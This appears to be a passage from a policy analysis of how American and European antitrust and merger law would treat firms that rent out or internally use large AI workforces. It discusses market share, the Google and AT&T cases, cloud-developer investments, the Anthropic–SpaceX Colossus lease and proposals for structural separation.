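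### Whether 60 per cent is a monopoly

In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 per cent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful and that 33 per cent was certainly too little. The 90, 64 and 33 per cent figures came from different ways of calculating Alcoa's share of the aluminium market. The lowest left out the metal that Alcoa used in its own factories. Hand included it because every pan or cable that Alcoa made reduced the demand for other suppliers' aluminium.

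The same reasoning would apply to AI workers that a firm uses internally. When the example firm sells insurance, it takes business from insurers that might have rented AI workers from one of its rivals. A court that followed Hand would count all 60 million of the firm's AI workers, while a court that looked only at rentals would count 45 million. The result also depends on how many AI workers the rivals rent out.

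| Market | Example firm's share |
|---|---|
| AI workers for rent, if the rivals rent out all 40 million of theirs | 53% |
| AI workers for rent, if the rivals rent out none | 100% |
| All AI workers, including internal use | 60% |
| All AI workers plus 100 million people doing the same tasks | 30% |
| Any one of the 30 product markets | 15% at most |

Market share is only indirect evidence of power over prices. If the example firm's rivals could rent more chips and start another 20 million AI workers within a month, the firm could not charge much above cost even with 60 per cent of the market. It could during a chip shortage, so the government's case would be stronger then.

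### Growth by merit and growth by exclusion

Even if the government proves that a firm has monopoly power in renting out AI workers, *Grinnell* protects the firm if it gained that power by training the best model. Google makes a similar argument in its appeal in the search case. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google told the court that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The dispute in that case is over what counts as competition on the merits.

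The two Google cases give examples of conduct that can break antitrust law. Google paid phone makers and carriers to make its search engine the exclusive default, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. In advertising technology, publishers that wanted to use Google's leading ad exchange also had to use its publisher software (Vaheesan (2026), *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). The example firm would take a similar risk if it gave discounts only to customers that rented no AI workers elsewhere, or refused to rent its best AI engineers to customers that did not also rent its accounting agents.

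A firm runs much less antitrust risk if it keeps its AI workers for itself. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, explains that American firms may generally choose whom they deal with. The main exception comes from a 1985 case in which a company with three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint pass with the fourth. It then refused to sell lift tickets to its smaller rival or to accept the rival's vouchers, which covered the full ticket price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because a jury could infer that it had given up profitable sales to harm a competitor.

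Later courts have kept the exception narrow. In a case against Facebook, a federal court required that the monopolist had previously dealt with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit; still sold the same product to similar customers; and gave up short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to harm competition. Slawson applies this test to a cloud company that dominates its market. The company would almost certainly lose in court if it cut off every AI developer but its partner and left the spare chips idle. If it instead moved the chips to its own AI division, it would win if its models became much better, and probably even if they improved only slightly, because a slight improvement is a conceivable reason other than harming competition.

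Oddly, under the profit test, the more the example firm can earn by using its AI workers itself, the safer it is in withdrawing them from customers. Suppose it takes back the AI workers that an insurer rents at $6,000 a year, and uses them to sell insurance that brings in $8,000 a worker. The firm has sacrificed no profit, so it has a good defence, and the founder now directs AI workers whose tasks the insurer used to set.

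Slawson would change the law to require a supplier to run its compute business as if it had no AI business to favour, so its own developers would compete with outsiders for capacity. This might protect the insurer from spiteful treatment, but it would not help if the firm's insurance division could afford to pay more. Stronger rules that require equal access raise further problems.

### Why AI workers with one owner cannot conspire

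Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. An agreement needs at least two parties, and in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) the Supreme Court decided that a company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one party. The Court acknowledged that this left a gap in the law, because a single firm can restrain trade without coming close to a monopoly.

AI could make that gap much larger. Suppose a city has 1,000 freelance bookkeepers. If they agree on a minimum fee, they commit a crime. But a firm that takes over their business with 1,000 AI workers and gives them all the same price list has only set its own prices. Section 1 does not apply even if the AI workers share information freely and divide the city into territories.

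Rented AI workers are different. Suppose two competing insurers rent AI workers from the example firm to set their premiums. The insurers are separate businesses, so *Copperweld* does not protect them, and if they knowingly let the supplier coordinate their prices, a court could find a conspiracy with the supplier at its centre. If copies of the same model merely arrive at the same premium, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Even so, section 1 covers more of what AI workers do when separate customers direct them. (It also makes frontier developers nervous about agreeing on safety measures, which has led to proposals for an exemption.)

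If the founder still wholly owned both halves of the example firm after a break-up, most courts would probably treat them as a single enterprise under *Copperweld*, and the founder could lawfully set the same prices for both.

### Fifteen per cent of thirty markets

The government would find it even harder to challenge the example firm's 15 million internal AI workers. The firm uses them in 30 markets and has at most 15 per cent of any one of them, less than half the share that Hand thought was certainly too small for a monopoly. A charge of attempted monopolisation would also fail, because the government would have to show a dangerous probability that the firm would gain a monopoly.

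The government also could not combine the 30 markets into one, because products such as bridges and insurance policies are not substitutes for each other. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up US Steel, then one of the largest companies in the world, and said that mere size was no offence. The example firm could therefore enter 300 more markets on the same terms without coming any closer to violating section 2.

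Some scholars think looking at one market at a time misses how large technology companies work. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi argue that Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft control "ecosystems" of connected markets, in which data and customers gained in one market strengthen the company in the others. Their argument is a good reason to examine how the example firm's rental business helps its insurance business. It applies less to size itself, because the companies they describe each dominate several markets, while the example firm dominates none of the 30 in which it uses its own AI workers.

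If a firm uses AI labour to enter 30 markets and customers in each can still choose other sellers, a court might be right to leave it alone on competition grounds. The firm may even have made all 30 markets more competitive by entering them. The objection to its size is about how much of the economy one founder controls, and a judge cannot weigh that under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

### Abuse of dominance in the European Union

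Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Dominance is easier to prove than monopoly under American law, because European courts presume it when a firm holds about 50 per cent of a market. The example firm would therefore probably count as dominant in renting out AI workers. Dominance is lawful, and so is reaching it through a better product, but a dominant firm has a special responsibility not to weaken the remaining competition.

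An American monopolist that gained its position lawfully may charge whatever customers will pay, so the supplier in Athey and Scott Morton's model could do all its damage without breaking the Sherman Act. In Europe, unfair prices can be an abuse in themselves, so the same supplier could face a case over excessive prices. The European Commission has brought few such cases because it is hard to say what a fair price would be, especially when most of a product's cost is research.

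European law is also stricter than US law with a supplier that competes against its own customers. Suppose the example firm rents an AI worker to insurers for $6,000 and runs the same worker itself for $5,000. It cuts its own insurance premiums until each AI worker brings in only $5,500. The firm still makes $500 a worker, but an equally efficient insurer that rents the worker loses $500. European courts call this a margin squeeze and treat it as an abuse. In 2009 the US Supreme Court rejected such claims against firms that have no duty to supply their rivals and whose retail prices cover their costs.

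A dominant firm in Europe may also have to supply a rival, though normally only with something the rival cannot do without. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court relaxed that condition for platforms built for other companies to use as well as their owner. A firm that rents out AI workers might come under the relaxed rule, while a developer that had used them only internally would keep the protection of the stricter condition. This might lead some developers never to rent out their best model.

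The Commission would still need to show that the example firm is dominant in at least one market. It could act if the firm used its strength in AI labour to squeeze insurers, but not merely because the firm operates in 30 markets.

### Conduct orders and the Google cases

The Supreme Court has called the forced sale of part of a business the "most effective" antitrust remedy, and Vaheesan quotes this to criticise the judges in both Google cases.

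In the search case, the government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. Judge Amit Mehta refused both requests in September 2025. He wrote that the government had "overreached" in asking for Chrome because Google had not used the browser to carry out its illegal restraints (quoted in MLex). Google may still pay to be the default, but it may not demand exclusivity, including for its Gemini AI app. It must also share some search data with competitors. The final judgment, issued in December 2025, set up a six-year framework, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

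Generative AI was a large part of the reason for Mehta's restraint. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote. No witness at the earlier trial had described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing made them central, according to Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*. Chatbots were not yet close to replacing Google's search engine, but Mehta thought they "may yet prove to be game changers" and preferred to let the market work, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reports.

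Google is one of the leading AI developers, so it might gain from the technology that was supposed to limit its market power. Brennan (2025), in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*, notes that the government at first asked that Google sell its interests in rival AI companies. A supplier of AI labour could use Google's defence, perhaps more easily, because new models appear every few months and its lawyers could nearly always point to one that might soon overtake it.

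Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in the advertising case. Her decision, unsealed in September 2026, ordered Google to change its conduct but left its advertising business whole. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American enforcers have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

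The search case is not over either. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. That date would be more than six years after the government sued, so a remedy based on the trial evidence could apply to a very different company. Stucke and Ezrachi conclude from the history of the large platforms that keeping a market open is much easier than reopening it later.

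### From AT&T to OpenAI

The best-known modern break-up, that of the telephone company AT&T, took even longer. The Justice Department sued in November 1974, the two sides settled in 1982, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance service and equipment business but gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional ones. The government had argued that AT&T used its control of local lines to hold back competitors in long distance, and the break-up ended that control. By the mid-1990s AT&T's share of the long-distance market had fallen from around nine tenths to about half.

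AT&T was comparatively easy to divide because each local company already had its own territory, wires and staff, and no single shareholder controlled the whole. But some of the pieces recombined in 2005, when one of the regional companies bought what remained of AT&T and took its name.

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the government to break up OpenAI, mainly out of concern for jobs. Tangermann, in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Breakup of OpenAI*, describes the idea as a serious long shot and notes that customers can use Google's or Anthropic's models instead. OpenAI replied that it competes with much larger companies and has grown because people find its products useful. On the estimates given earlier, OpenAI used about 28 per cent of the compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, and 11 per cent of the world's. Both shares are too small to count as a monopoly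 by Judge Hand's standard. The government might find a narrower market in which OpenAI has a larger share, but it would still have to prove exclusionary conduct.

A break-up would also be a poor way to protect jobs. If two successors to OpenAI competed on price, AI labour would get cheaper and employers would probably use more of it. Athey and Scott Morton's model gives some reason to want cheaper AI labour anyway, because displaced workers would at least pay less for what they buy.

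In the same news report, Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, says he would separate chip companies from cloud companies and cloud companies from AI models. Congress could require this by statute without a finding of monopoly.

### Dividing an AI workforce

If a court did order the example firm to split in two, the task would be easier in one respect than dividing AT&T, because the firm's most valuable asset is a file that can be copied. Each successor could take a complete copy of the model and half the chips, and run 30 million AI workers from the first day.

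The lasting cost of a split would come from training later models twice. With the earlier figures of $10 billion to train a model and $5,000 to run an AI worker for a year, the average cost of a worker would rise from $5,167 to $5,333, about 3 per cent. If training cost $100 billion, the average would rise from $6,667 to $8,333, or 25 per cent. A judge who had seen only the first estimate might order a split that later became expensive.

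Dividing the chips between a firm's successors would be hard. OpenAI and Anthropic still rent most of theirs, so a court would be dividing leases, and the owners of the data centres would have a say in the new terms. Capacity can also become concentrated again quickly. Suppose two successors start with 30 million AI workers each, and one quadruples its workforce each year while the other doubles it. After two years they have 480 million and 120 million. The faster one then has 80 per cent of their combined total, without having bought the other or done anything illegal.

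To prevent this, a court could bar the successors from merging, leasing chips to each other or sharing new models for some years, but it could not easily stop one from outperforming the other. The more such rules it added, the more it would have to supervise both companies, which a clean break is supposed to avoid.

Two successor companies with copies of the same model might not compete very hard at first. Their AI workers would reason alike about prices and could settle on the same high price without any agreement. The companies would lose the protection of *Copperweld*, but a prosecutor would have no conspiracy to prove. This problem should fade as each company trains new models, unless they train them in the same way.

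A court might do better to leave the firm whole and order it to license its model to several rivals. This has a precedent in a 1956 settlement that required AT&T to license nearly all its existing patents free of charge, including those on the transistor. Any licensee with enough chips could then run AI workers as good as the firm's. But the licensed model would soon be out of date, and the firm might spend less on training if it expected to have to give away the next model too.

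A court could not order any of these remedies just because the firm was large. American courts want a connection between the illegal conduct and the business they break up, as the Chrome ruling shows. If the example firm won 50 per cent of the market with a better model and another 10 per cent through exclusive contracts, a judge would most likely cancel the contracts. The founder would still direct the same 15 million internal AI workers, and would have some more available if customers left.

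### Bills that would widen the law

In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a new version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. It would stop the largest online platforms from favouring their own products, or from applying their terms unequally, where this would materially harm competition. According to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), a platform also could not make access depend on buying its unrelated products, use a business customer's private data to build a competing product, or punish anyone for reporting a suspected violation. The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce the act.

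The rule about private data is the most relevant to AI labour. A developer whose AI workers handle an insurer's claims could learn a lot about running an insurance company, and the bill would bar a covered platform from using that knowledge to compete with the insurer. A breach might be hard to prove if the developer had used the knowledge to train a general model.

But the bill may not cover the most important suppliers of AI labour. It applies to companies with average annual revenue of at least $175 billion whose platforms reach at least 34 per cent of Americans over the age of 12 each month, roughly 100 million people. Anthropic, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, falls far below the revenue threshold. The example firm would pass the revenue test, since 45 million AI workers at $6,000 each bring in $270 billion a year. It would fail the user test because it rents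 to thousands of businesses rather than to the public. The 2022 and 2023 versions had an alternative threshold of 100,000 business users, which a large supplier of AI labour would be more likely to meet.

Similar bills passed committees in both chambers in 2021 and 2022 but then died. ITIF and more than 30 other groups oppose the new bill because it would regulate companies without proof that they have market power. They also cite the Google cases as evidence that existing law is enough, an argument that looked stronger in June than after the advertising decision in September. The technology industry was still campaigning against the bill that month, when CCIA published *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

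A broader approach would bring the European idea of dominance into American law. In 2021 New York's Senate passed a bill that would have prohibited abuse of a dominant position and presumed that a seller with 40 per cent of a market was dominant, but the Assembly did not take it up. Under that rule, the example firm would be presumed dominant in renting out AI workers whether its share was 53 or 60 per cent, so it could no longer argue over whether that share made it a monopolist. The rule would still not reach its internal AI workforce, which accounts for 15 per cent or less of each market.

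## Mergers, cloud partnerships and compute leases

Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies only when a firm has a monopoly or is close to getting one. Merger law can apply much earlier. Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914) prohibits buying a company's shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the government has to show only that harm is likely. Section 7 is the law most likely to stop the example firm if it tried to grow by buying its rivals.

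### How American merger review works

Since 1976, companies have had to report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing them. Bracewell's *FTC announces HSR notification threshold and filing fee increases for 2026* gives the current threshold as $133.9 million. A deal worth less than $535.5 million must be reported only if the companies are also above a certain size, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*. After reporting a deal, the companies usually have to wait 30 days before completing it. If one of the agencies asks for more documents, the review can take most of a year. If the agency still objects, it can ask a court to block the deal.

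The agencies learn less from these filings than they would like. In 2024 the FTC rewrote the form to make companies describe where they compete and what they supply to each other. A federal judge in Texas set the new form aside in February 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *Recent Developments in U.S. Merger Enforcement*). By March the agencies were asking for comments on another replacement (Koenig, 2026, *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*). Information about supply would be especially useful for AI deals, which are often between a developer and a company that sells it compute.

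Undoing a merger is much harder than stopping one. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued over the purchase in 2020. It lost in November 2025 because it could not show that the company, by then called Meta, still had a monopoly.

### The numerical test and the example firm

The agencies use guidelines from December 2023 to decide which mergers to challenge. The Trump administration confirmed in February 2025 that it would keep them (WilmerHale, *Here to Stay?*, 2025). *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) quotes an FTC lawyer who found the guidelines helpful for AI mergers because the field changes so fast.

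Under these guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, and Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) said it was too early to tell how much they would change judges' reasoning. The 30 per cent figure has a firmer basis because the Supreme Court used it in 1963 to block a merger between two Philadelphia banks.

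If the example firm bought a rival with 10 million AI workers, the index for AI labour would rise by 2 × 60 × 10 = 1,200, to 5,400. That is twelve times the rise needed to trigger the presumption, and buying even a rival with 1 per cent of the country's AI workers would trigger it.

The result depends on a court agreeing that all AI workers belong to one market. If the court instead counted AI workers by who sets their tasks, and the rivals kept all of theirs for internal use, the example firm would have 15 per cent of the market and the rival 10 per cent. The merger would raise the index by only 300, from 825 to 1,125, and give the merged firm 25 per cent of the market, so there would be no presumption of harm. Yet the number of AI workers the founder directs internally would rise from 15 million to 25 million.

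Companies can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new competitors would soon enter or that the target was about to fail anyway. A developer that could not pay for its next training run might argue convincingly that it was about to fail.

The agencies may also approve a merger if the companies sell the part of the business where they overlap. *USA Trends and Developments* (Justus, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026) reports that both agencies were open to such settlements in early 2026. If the example firm bought the rival and then sold the chips behind the rival's 10 million AI workers to a newcomer, the index would return to 4,200. But the firm could keep the rival's researchers and a copy of its model, which may have been what it most wanted, and rent other chips to run the model. A useful settlement would have to cover the model and the staff as well.

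### Different definitions of a merger in Europe

The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also ask whether a merger would harm competition, but they define a merger differently. Under EU law, a merger requires a lasting change in control, meaning that one company gains decisive influence over another. Companies usually have to notify the Commission and wait for approval only if at least two of them have large sales in the EU.

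British law covers looser ties, so the CMA can investigate when a company gains "material influence" over another, perhaps through a minority stake and a board seat. Notification is voluntary. The CMA generally has jurisdiction only if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million or the companies have a large enough share of UK supply. A young developer with a very good model and few customers could fall below the thresholds in both systems.

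### Investments that come back as cloud spending

Control of AI labour can also pass between firms without a merger. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) examined Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, then worth $8 billion and $2.55 billion. FTC staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud service, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending".

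Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which must spend $8 billion of it on the investor's cloud. If providing that service costs the cloud company $5 billion, the company gets its $10 billion stake for a net $7 billion. At the $5,000 per AI worker assumed earlier, the developer's $8 billion buys enough compute to run 1.6 million AI workers for a year, if none of the compute is used for training.

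The developer still trains the model and its customers set most of the tasks, but the investor can gain influence in other ways. Some of the partnerships the FTC examined gave the cloud company a right to be consulted, or limited the developer's use of other clouds. Investors also saw confidential plans and sales figures. The FTC's summary of the report quotes one cloud company describing this information as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". A cloud company can use this information to plan its own competing models.

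The staff report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted to publish it but objected to the section on possible harms, arguing that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) advised readers to skip that section or read it very sceptically. Three days later he became the agency's chair. As of August, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still called the report's significance uncertain.

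The CMA looked at five deals between large technology companies and AI developers and stopped none of them.

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but unlikely to harm competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Turnover and share of supply too low |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |
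| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no new control |

The European Commission also decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. But an investor can have great influence without control. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the rest of the staff, most of whom threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within days.

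Amazon's stake in Anthropic has since grown to about $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026), with $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in nonvoting preferred stock. These holdings let Amazon profit from Anthropic's AI workers but give it no vote on what they do. In the United States, investors normally do not have to make a merger filing for such holdings until they convert them into voting shares. Section 7 covers shares of any kind, so the government could still challenge the investment, but it would have to learn the terms another way.

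### Hiring the people and licensing the technology

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and paid to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google with Character.AI in August. The large company gets the researchers and the right to use the model, while the smaller company continues to exist, at least as a legal entity.

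In the United States, a company's employees do not count as assets that a buyer must report, and a non-exclusive licence normally needs no filing. The UK's CMA, by contrast, treated Inflection's team and know-how as a business that Microsoft had acquired, although it cleared the deal. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for an ordinary EU review. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review it anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

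Such a deal would barely change the concentration index at first. If the example firm hired away a rival's researchers, the rival would still have its chips and its 10 million AI workers the next day. But its model would be out of date within a year or so, and it might have nobody left to train another. The rival could then rent its chips to the example firm or license a model from it, and by then a merger authority would have little competition left to protect.

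### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

A lease can move a large AI workforce much faster. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train its Grok models. The deal gave Anthropic access to more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. At the rate Epoch used for OpenAI, that capacity is enough for about 4.4 million AI workers, though the conversion is very uncertain. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly for inference.

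A merger that raised the five-developer index by the same amount, about 140 points, would meet the test for presumed harm, but a lease that either side can cancel at short notice would not normally require a merger filing.

The lease may have helped competition. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, reports an analyst's view that Grok had too few users to fill the data centre, while Anthropic had more users than it could serve. Blocking it might have left chips idle and made Anthropic a weaker rival to OpenAI and Google.

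Anthropic chooses which models run on the chips it leases from SpaceX, and its customers set most of the tasks. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, can take the chips away but cannot tell the AI workers what to do. According to SpaceX's filing for its share sale, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. About a week later, Musk described the agreement as a 180-day lease that can then be cancelled on 90 days' notice. He also said that SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* notes that the filing had not mentioned a six-month term.

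Musk also claimed a right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counted as harm. Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. SpaceX hardly needs one after any minimum term ends, though, because it can then give notice for any reason.

This power will probably weaken as Anthropic adds other suppliers. Its agreement with Amazon and its agreement with Google and Broadcom each cover up to 5 gigawatts, more than 16 times the capacity of Colossus 1, although much of that will take years to build. Until then, losing Colossus 1 could force Anthropic to ration its service. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX was still leasing compute to Anthropic, and also to Google, in the third quarter of 2026.

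A lease between competitors could also break the ban on agreements that restrain trade, for example if the owner forbade the tenant from entering a line of business. American companies have had little recent official advice on this. The antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of the Biden administration. In February 2026 they began asking what should replace them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

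### SpaceX's purchases of xAI and Cursor

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk already ran both companies, so the purchase did not give anyone new the power to direct xAI's AI workers. SpaceX had no large AI business of its own, so the concentration index for AI labour would hardly have changed. But the deal gave xAI access to the money of a much larger company with income from rockets and satellite internet. Merger review is poorly suited to a deal like this because regulators assess whether competition between the two companies will be lost, not how much one person controls.

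Cursor is a tool that programmers use to give coding tasks to AI agents. In April 2026 its parent company, Anysphere, gave SpaceX an exclusive call option, which is a right to buy a company later on agreed terms. The merger filing also refers to a "Compute Agreement" between the two companies, according to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, according to Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis (2026). It had completed the regulatory steps for the purchase by mid-August, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026).

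An option to buy shares does not normally need a merger filing until the holder exercises it. SpaceX could therefore keep other buyers away for two months before it had to notify anyone. If Cursor had also come to depend on SpaceX's chips during that time, it would have struggled more to become independent again after a failed merger.

Cursor had offered models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but SpaceX can now make Grok the default, charge more for the others or drop them. That would increase the number of AI workers SpaceX supplies, although programmers would still decide what they work on. A merger authority could object if this shut rivals out of an important route to customers. SpaceX may also learn from Cursor how programmers divide up and check AI work, which would help it train better coding agents, but that looks more like an ordinary benefit of buying a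 good company.

### Making compute contracts notifiable

A legislature could require companies to report large compute contracts as they report mergers. There are precedents for requiring reports of deals below the usual merger thresholds. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to tell the Commission about every planned merger in the digital sector, however small, and in 2024 the French competition authority suggested that these platforms also disclose minority stakes. In the United States, an FTC study of five large technology companies found that they made 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that they did not have to report. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, responded by calling for a closer look at the reporting rules. None of these measures would cover an ordinary lease of chips.

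The Colossus lease shows why giving an authority access to compute contracts might be useful. The public learned the lease's price only because SpaceX was about to sell shares, and Musk's account of how long it would last still differed from the one in the filing. An authority with the contract could see who may cancel it, on what grounds, and whether the tenant may rent elsewhere. It could also add up one company's contracts with many suppliers, which no single supplier can do.

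A dollar threshold would cover too many compute leases. Anthropic pays SpaceX $133.9 million, the current threshold for mergers, about every three days. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run perhaps 1.5 million AI workers, would leave out most ordinary cloud customers. The law would have to count related contracts together, or companies would split one large lease into several small ones. It would also have to cover renewals, since a company could lease a data centre for years through successive 90-day agreements.

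A mandatory waiting period is harder to justify. Anthropic wanted the capacity within a month, and a 30-day wait would have used up all of that time. The authority would also need a legal reason to object once it had read the contract. Section 7 might cover a long exclusive lease, because courts have interpreted the purchase of "assets" broadly, but it is doubtful whether it covers a short one. A duty to report without a duty to wait would therefore be easiest to defend. The authority could learn from the reports that one company was renting most of the available compute, or that a company could switch off a competitor's AI workers, but reporting alone would not change who directs any AI workers.

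### Growth without a deal

None of this would apply if the example firm built its own data centres. American law exempts ordinary purchases of goods from merger notification, so a firm can buy any number of chips without notifying regulators. SpaceX made $19.6 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, and Gerut cites forecasts of $197.4 billion for the 2028 fiscal year. Not all of that is for AI, but building on this scale could add far more AI workers than most mergers.

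Suppose the example firm doubled its AI workforce to 120 million while its rivals stayed the same size. It would have 75 per cent of the country's AI workers, and the index would rise to about 5,860, higher than if it had bought the rival. But the rivals would probably grow too. If all four companies tripled in size and used their workers as before, the index would still be 4,200, but the founder would direct 45 million AI workers internally instead of 15 million.

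## Separating lines of business and requiring equal access

A firm that builds its own data centres may become enormous without breaking an antitrust rule or making a deal that a merger authority could review. American railways, banks and telephone companies also grew partly by building, and Congress responded with rules about which businesses they could own and whom they had to serve. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes similar rules for parts of the AI industry.

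Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The lower layers have few suppliers. Sitaraman notes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. A company that controls a lower layer can overcharge rivals in the layers above, copy their products or serve its own products first. Railways and electricity companies could do the same to the businesses that depended on them, so Narechania and Sitaraman would regulate the lower layers much as governments regulate utilities.

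This case is stronger than market shares alone suggest, because cloud customers find it hard to leave. A move can take weeks or months of rewriting software, and the old supplier often charges a fee to send the data out. Amazon has about 28 per cent of the world cloud market, Microsoft 21 and Google 14 (Kirkwood, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, 2026). These shares contribute 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421 to the concentration index. Much smaller companies hold the rest, so the total is probably below 1,800. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) gives the three companies two-thirds of the market, close to the share of the top three American airlines (63 per cent) or broadband providers (68 per cent).

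### The argument against waiting

Narechania and Sitaraman think lawsuits are a poor way to govern such companies. Judges have made several kinds of antitrust claim hard to win. For example, a rival that complains of below-cost prices has to show that the seller could later recover its losses. Each case also deals with one defendant, and the businesses best placed to sue often depend on the company they would sue. An agency can write one rule for the whole industry before anyone suffers harm, and revise it later.

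They also warn about the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little to control a new technology well, but by the time they know enough, the industry is powerful enough to stop them. A founder who could assign a million AI workers to lobbying would be an extreme case of such power.

Goldstein and Salib draw the opposite conclusion about AI models, and would leave the market alone while competition stays strong. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the technology changes quickly but the structure of the industry does not. Their claim about the structure has held up better for chips than for the layers above. Many developers caught up with GPT-4. SpaceX now leases compute to both Anthropic and Google, so a list of regulated suppliers drawn up in 2024 would have missed an important one. Narechania and Sitaraman accept in a footnote that rules set in advance can do harm, for instance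 by making entry harder for new companies, and that the benefits have to outweigh that harm.

### Where to draw the line

Alongside licences and public cloud services, Narechania and Sitaraman recommend structural separation, which bars a firm in one line of business from owning another. They favour it mainly because it is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to check whether a company owns the forbidden business, not monitor how it treats each customer.

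A rule separating chips from cloud computing would affect Google most, since it designs chips for its own data centres. Narechania and Sitaraman would not separate the two yet, because designing them together may bring benefits. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests a narrower rule against chip designers investing in AI developers. The example firm buys its chips from other companies, so neither rule would take away any of its AI workers.

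Ramzanali's blueprint, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in September 2025, includes a draft bill to separate cloud computing from AI models. Starting twelve months after the bill became law, no company that rented out computing power could own or control a business that developed, sold or used AI models. Ramzanali gives the example of a stand-alone Amazon Web Services that shares no directors or staff with Amazon. The bill also covers any interest that gives a cloud company confidential information about a developer or influence over the developer's strategy, so Amazon might also have to give up its stake in Anthropic. Developers could then rent computing power from companies with no models of their own to favour. Congress has considered related bills on digital platforms but passed none of them.

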